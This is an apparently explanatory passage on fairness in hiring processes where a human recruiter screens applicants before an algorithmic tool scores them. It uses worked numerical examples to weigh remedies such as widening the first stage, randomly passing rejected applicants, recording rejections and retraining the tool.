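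Seeing grades can lead an employer to treat graduates with the same grade differently depending on their group. Suppose a college applies one standard to everyone, and its graduates' average ability is 70 in group A and 66 in group B. An employer that requires an expected ability of 64 hires all of them if it knows only these averages. If it also sees grades and weights the grade and the group average equally, it estimates the ability of a graduate with a grade of 60 at 65 in A and 63 in B, so it hires only the one from A.

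In a human-first process, the recruiter takes the place of the college and the tool's score takes the place of the grade. A strict recruiter could pass only candidates worth hiring, but once the employer also has a score, group averages can matter again if the person or algorithm interpreting it uses group membership. An employer that takes everyone above a fixed score treats equal scores equally, whatever the recruiter did.

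### Letting more people through

The simplest way to reduce the recruiter's influence is to let more people reach the tool. In the interview example, letting through 40% of each group instead of 10% raised the cumulative ratio from 0.70 to 0.91. The 2019 paper on local fairness proves that widening the first stage never lowers the best achievable quality of a fixed number of final selections, but that each additional place helps less. In the example, the first 100 extra interviews per group added 46 hires, and the next 200 added only 28.

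The proof assumes that the second stage makes the best possible use of the larger pool, which a tool that passes everyone above a fixed standard may not do. In the earlier example with the stricter recruiter, 504 of the 552 people selected (91%) were qualified. If the recruiter let everyone through, the cumulative ratio would rise from 0.70 to 1, but only 720 of the 960 people selected (75%) would be qualified.

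The burden also depends on what the second stage involves. Scoring another CV costs almost nothing, but a test or recorded interview takes up applicants' time and may discourage some of them.

If the recruiter judges one group less accurately, the employer could evaluate each candidate from that group more times. *Efficient candidate screening under multiple tests and implications for fairness* (Cohen, Lipton and Mansour, 2019) proves that when tests are noisier for one group, an employer who gives everyone the same number of tests and applies the same decision rule can't get the same outcomes in both groups. Suppose a single judgement is right 90% of the time for group A and 70% of the time for group B. If errors are independent, as the paper assumes, the employer needs the majority verdict of nine judgements to reach 90% for group B. Nine recruiters reading the same CV would make many of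 the same mistakes, so a different kind of evidence, such as a work sample, would probably help more than another reading.

### Passing some rejected applicants at random

Letting through a random sample of the people the recruiter rejected does little to correct a disparity directly. The stricter recruiter rejects 500 members of A and 700 of B, including 80 and 160 qualified people, respectively. If the employer lets through a random tenth of everyone rejected, the ratio among qualified people who reach the tool rises only from 0.75 to 0.78.

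The sample is much more useful for measurement. Suppose the employer finds out whether the 50 people from A and 70 from B are qualified, and the results match the true shares. It could then estimate that the recruiter passes 80% of A's qualified applicants and 60% of B's. The 20-point difference would be about 2.7 standard errors, which is statistically significant. The 95% range for the qualified share of B's applicants would be about 33% to 47%, whereas the survivors' outcomes alone only narrowed it to between 24% and 94%.

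The main support for the measure is this calculation and evidence from lending that a random sample helps lenders evaluate their models. No study has tested the measure in human-first hiring. The exploring algorithm that Li and colleagues tested is a more targeted way to learn about unfamiliar applicants.

It is hard to find out who is qualified. If the tool scores the 120 people and rejects most of them, the employer learns how the tool scores an unscreened pool but not how the rejected people would have performed. Hiring all 120 would be expensive, since 96 are unqualified. A thorough interview or a paid work trial would cost less but measure performance less reliably.

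### Recording everyone the recruiter rejects

Full records let an employer measure how closely the two stages agree, as well as the cumulative ratio. Parasurama and Ipeirotis could estimate the correlation between recruiters and managers only because the companies had kept the CVs and results of people who failed the first screen. They reweighted the data on shortlisted applicants, as Li and colleagues had done with interviewees, to estimate how managers would have rated all applicants.

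This reweighting requires some randomness in the recruiter's decisions. If a recruiter always rejects people without a certain degree, none of them reach the manager and there is nobody to give extra weight. Passing a few of these applicants at random would fill this gap. Unobserved factors are a problem here too, so it helps to record the reason for each rejection and which recruiter made it.

Keeping applications takes little effort, but noting reasons for 2,000 of them, at ten seconds each, would add about five and a half hours to the 33 the recruiter already spends. Records of group membership also raise the privacy problems described earlier.

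### Retraining the tool after the recruiter changes

Once a recruiter stops holding group B to a stricter standard, the employer has to retrain the tool so that it doesn't overrate B. The case for retraining is deduced from Rambachan and Roth's model, not based on evidence from a company.

Retraining on recent records alone leaves fewer examples, and the employer has to wait until the new hires have performance ratings. A random sample taken before the change could shorten the wait, because it would already include people from B who fail the old standard but pass the new one. In the meantime, the employer could have the tool ignore group membership, if the other inputs don't reveal it. In the simple example where both groups now pass at the same rate and are equally able, that would immediately stop the tool from wrongly favoring B.
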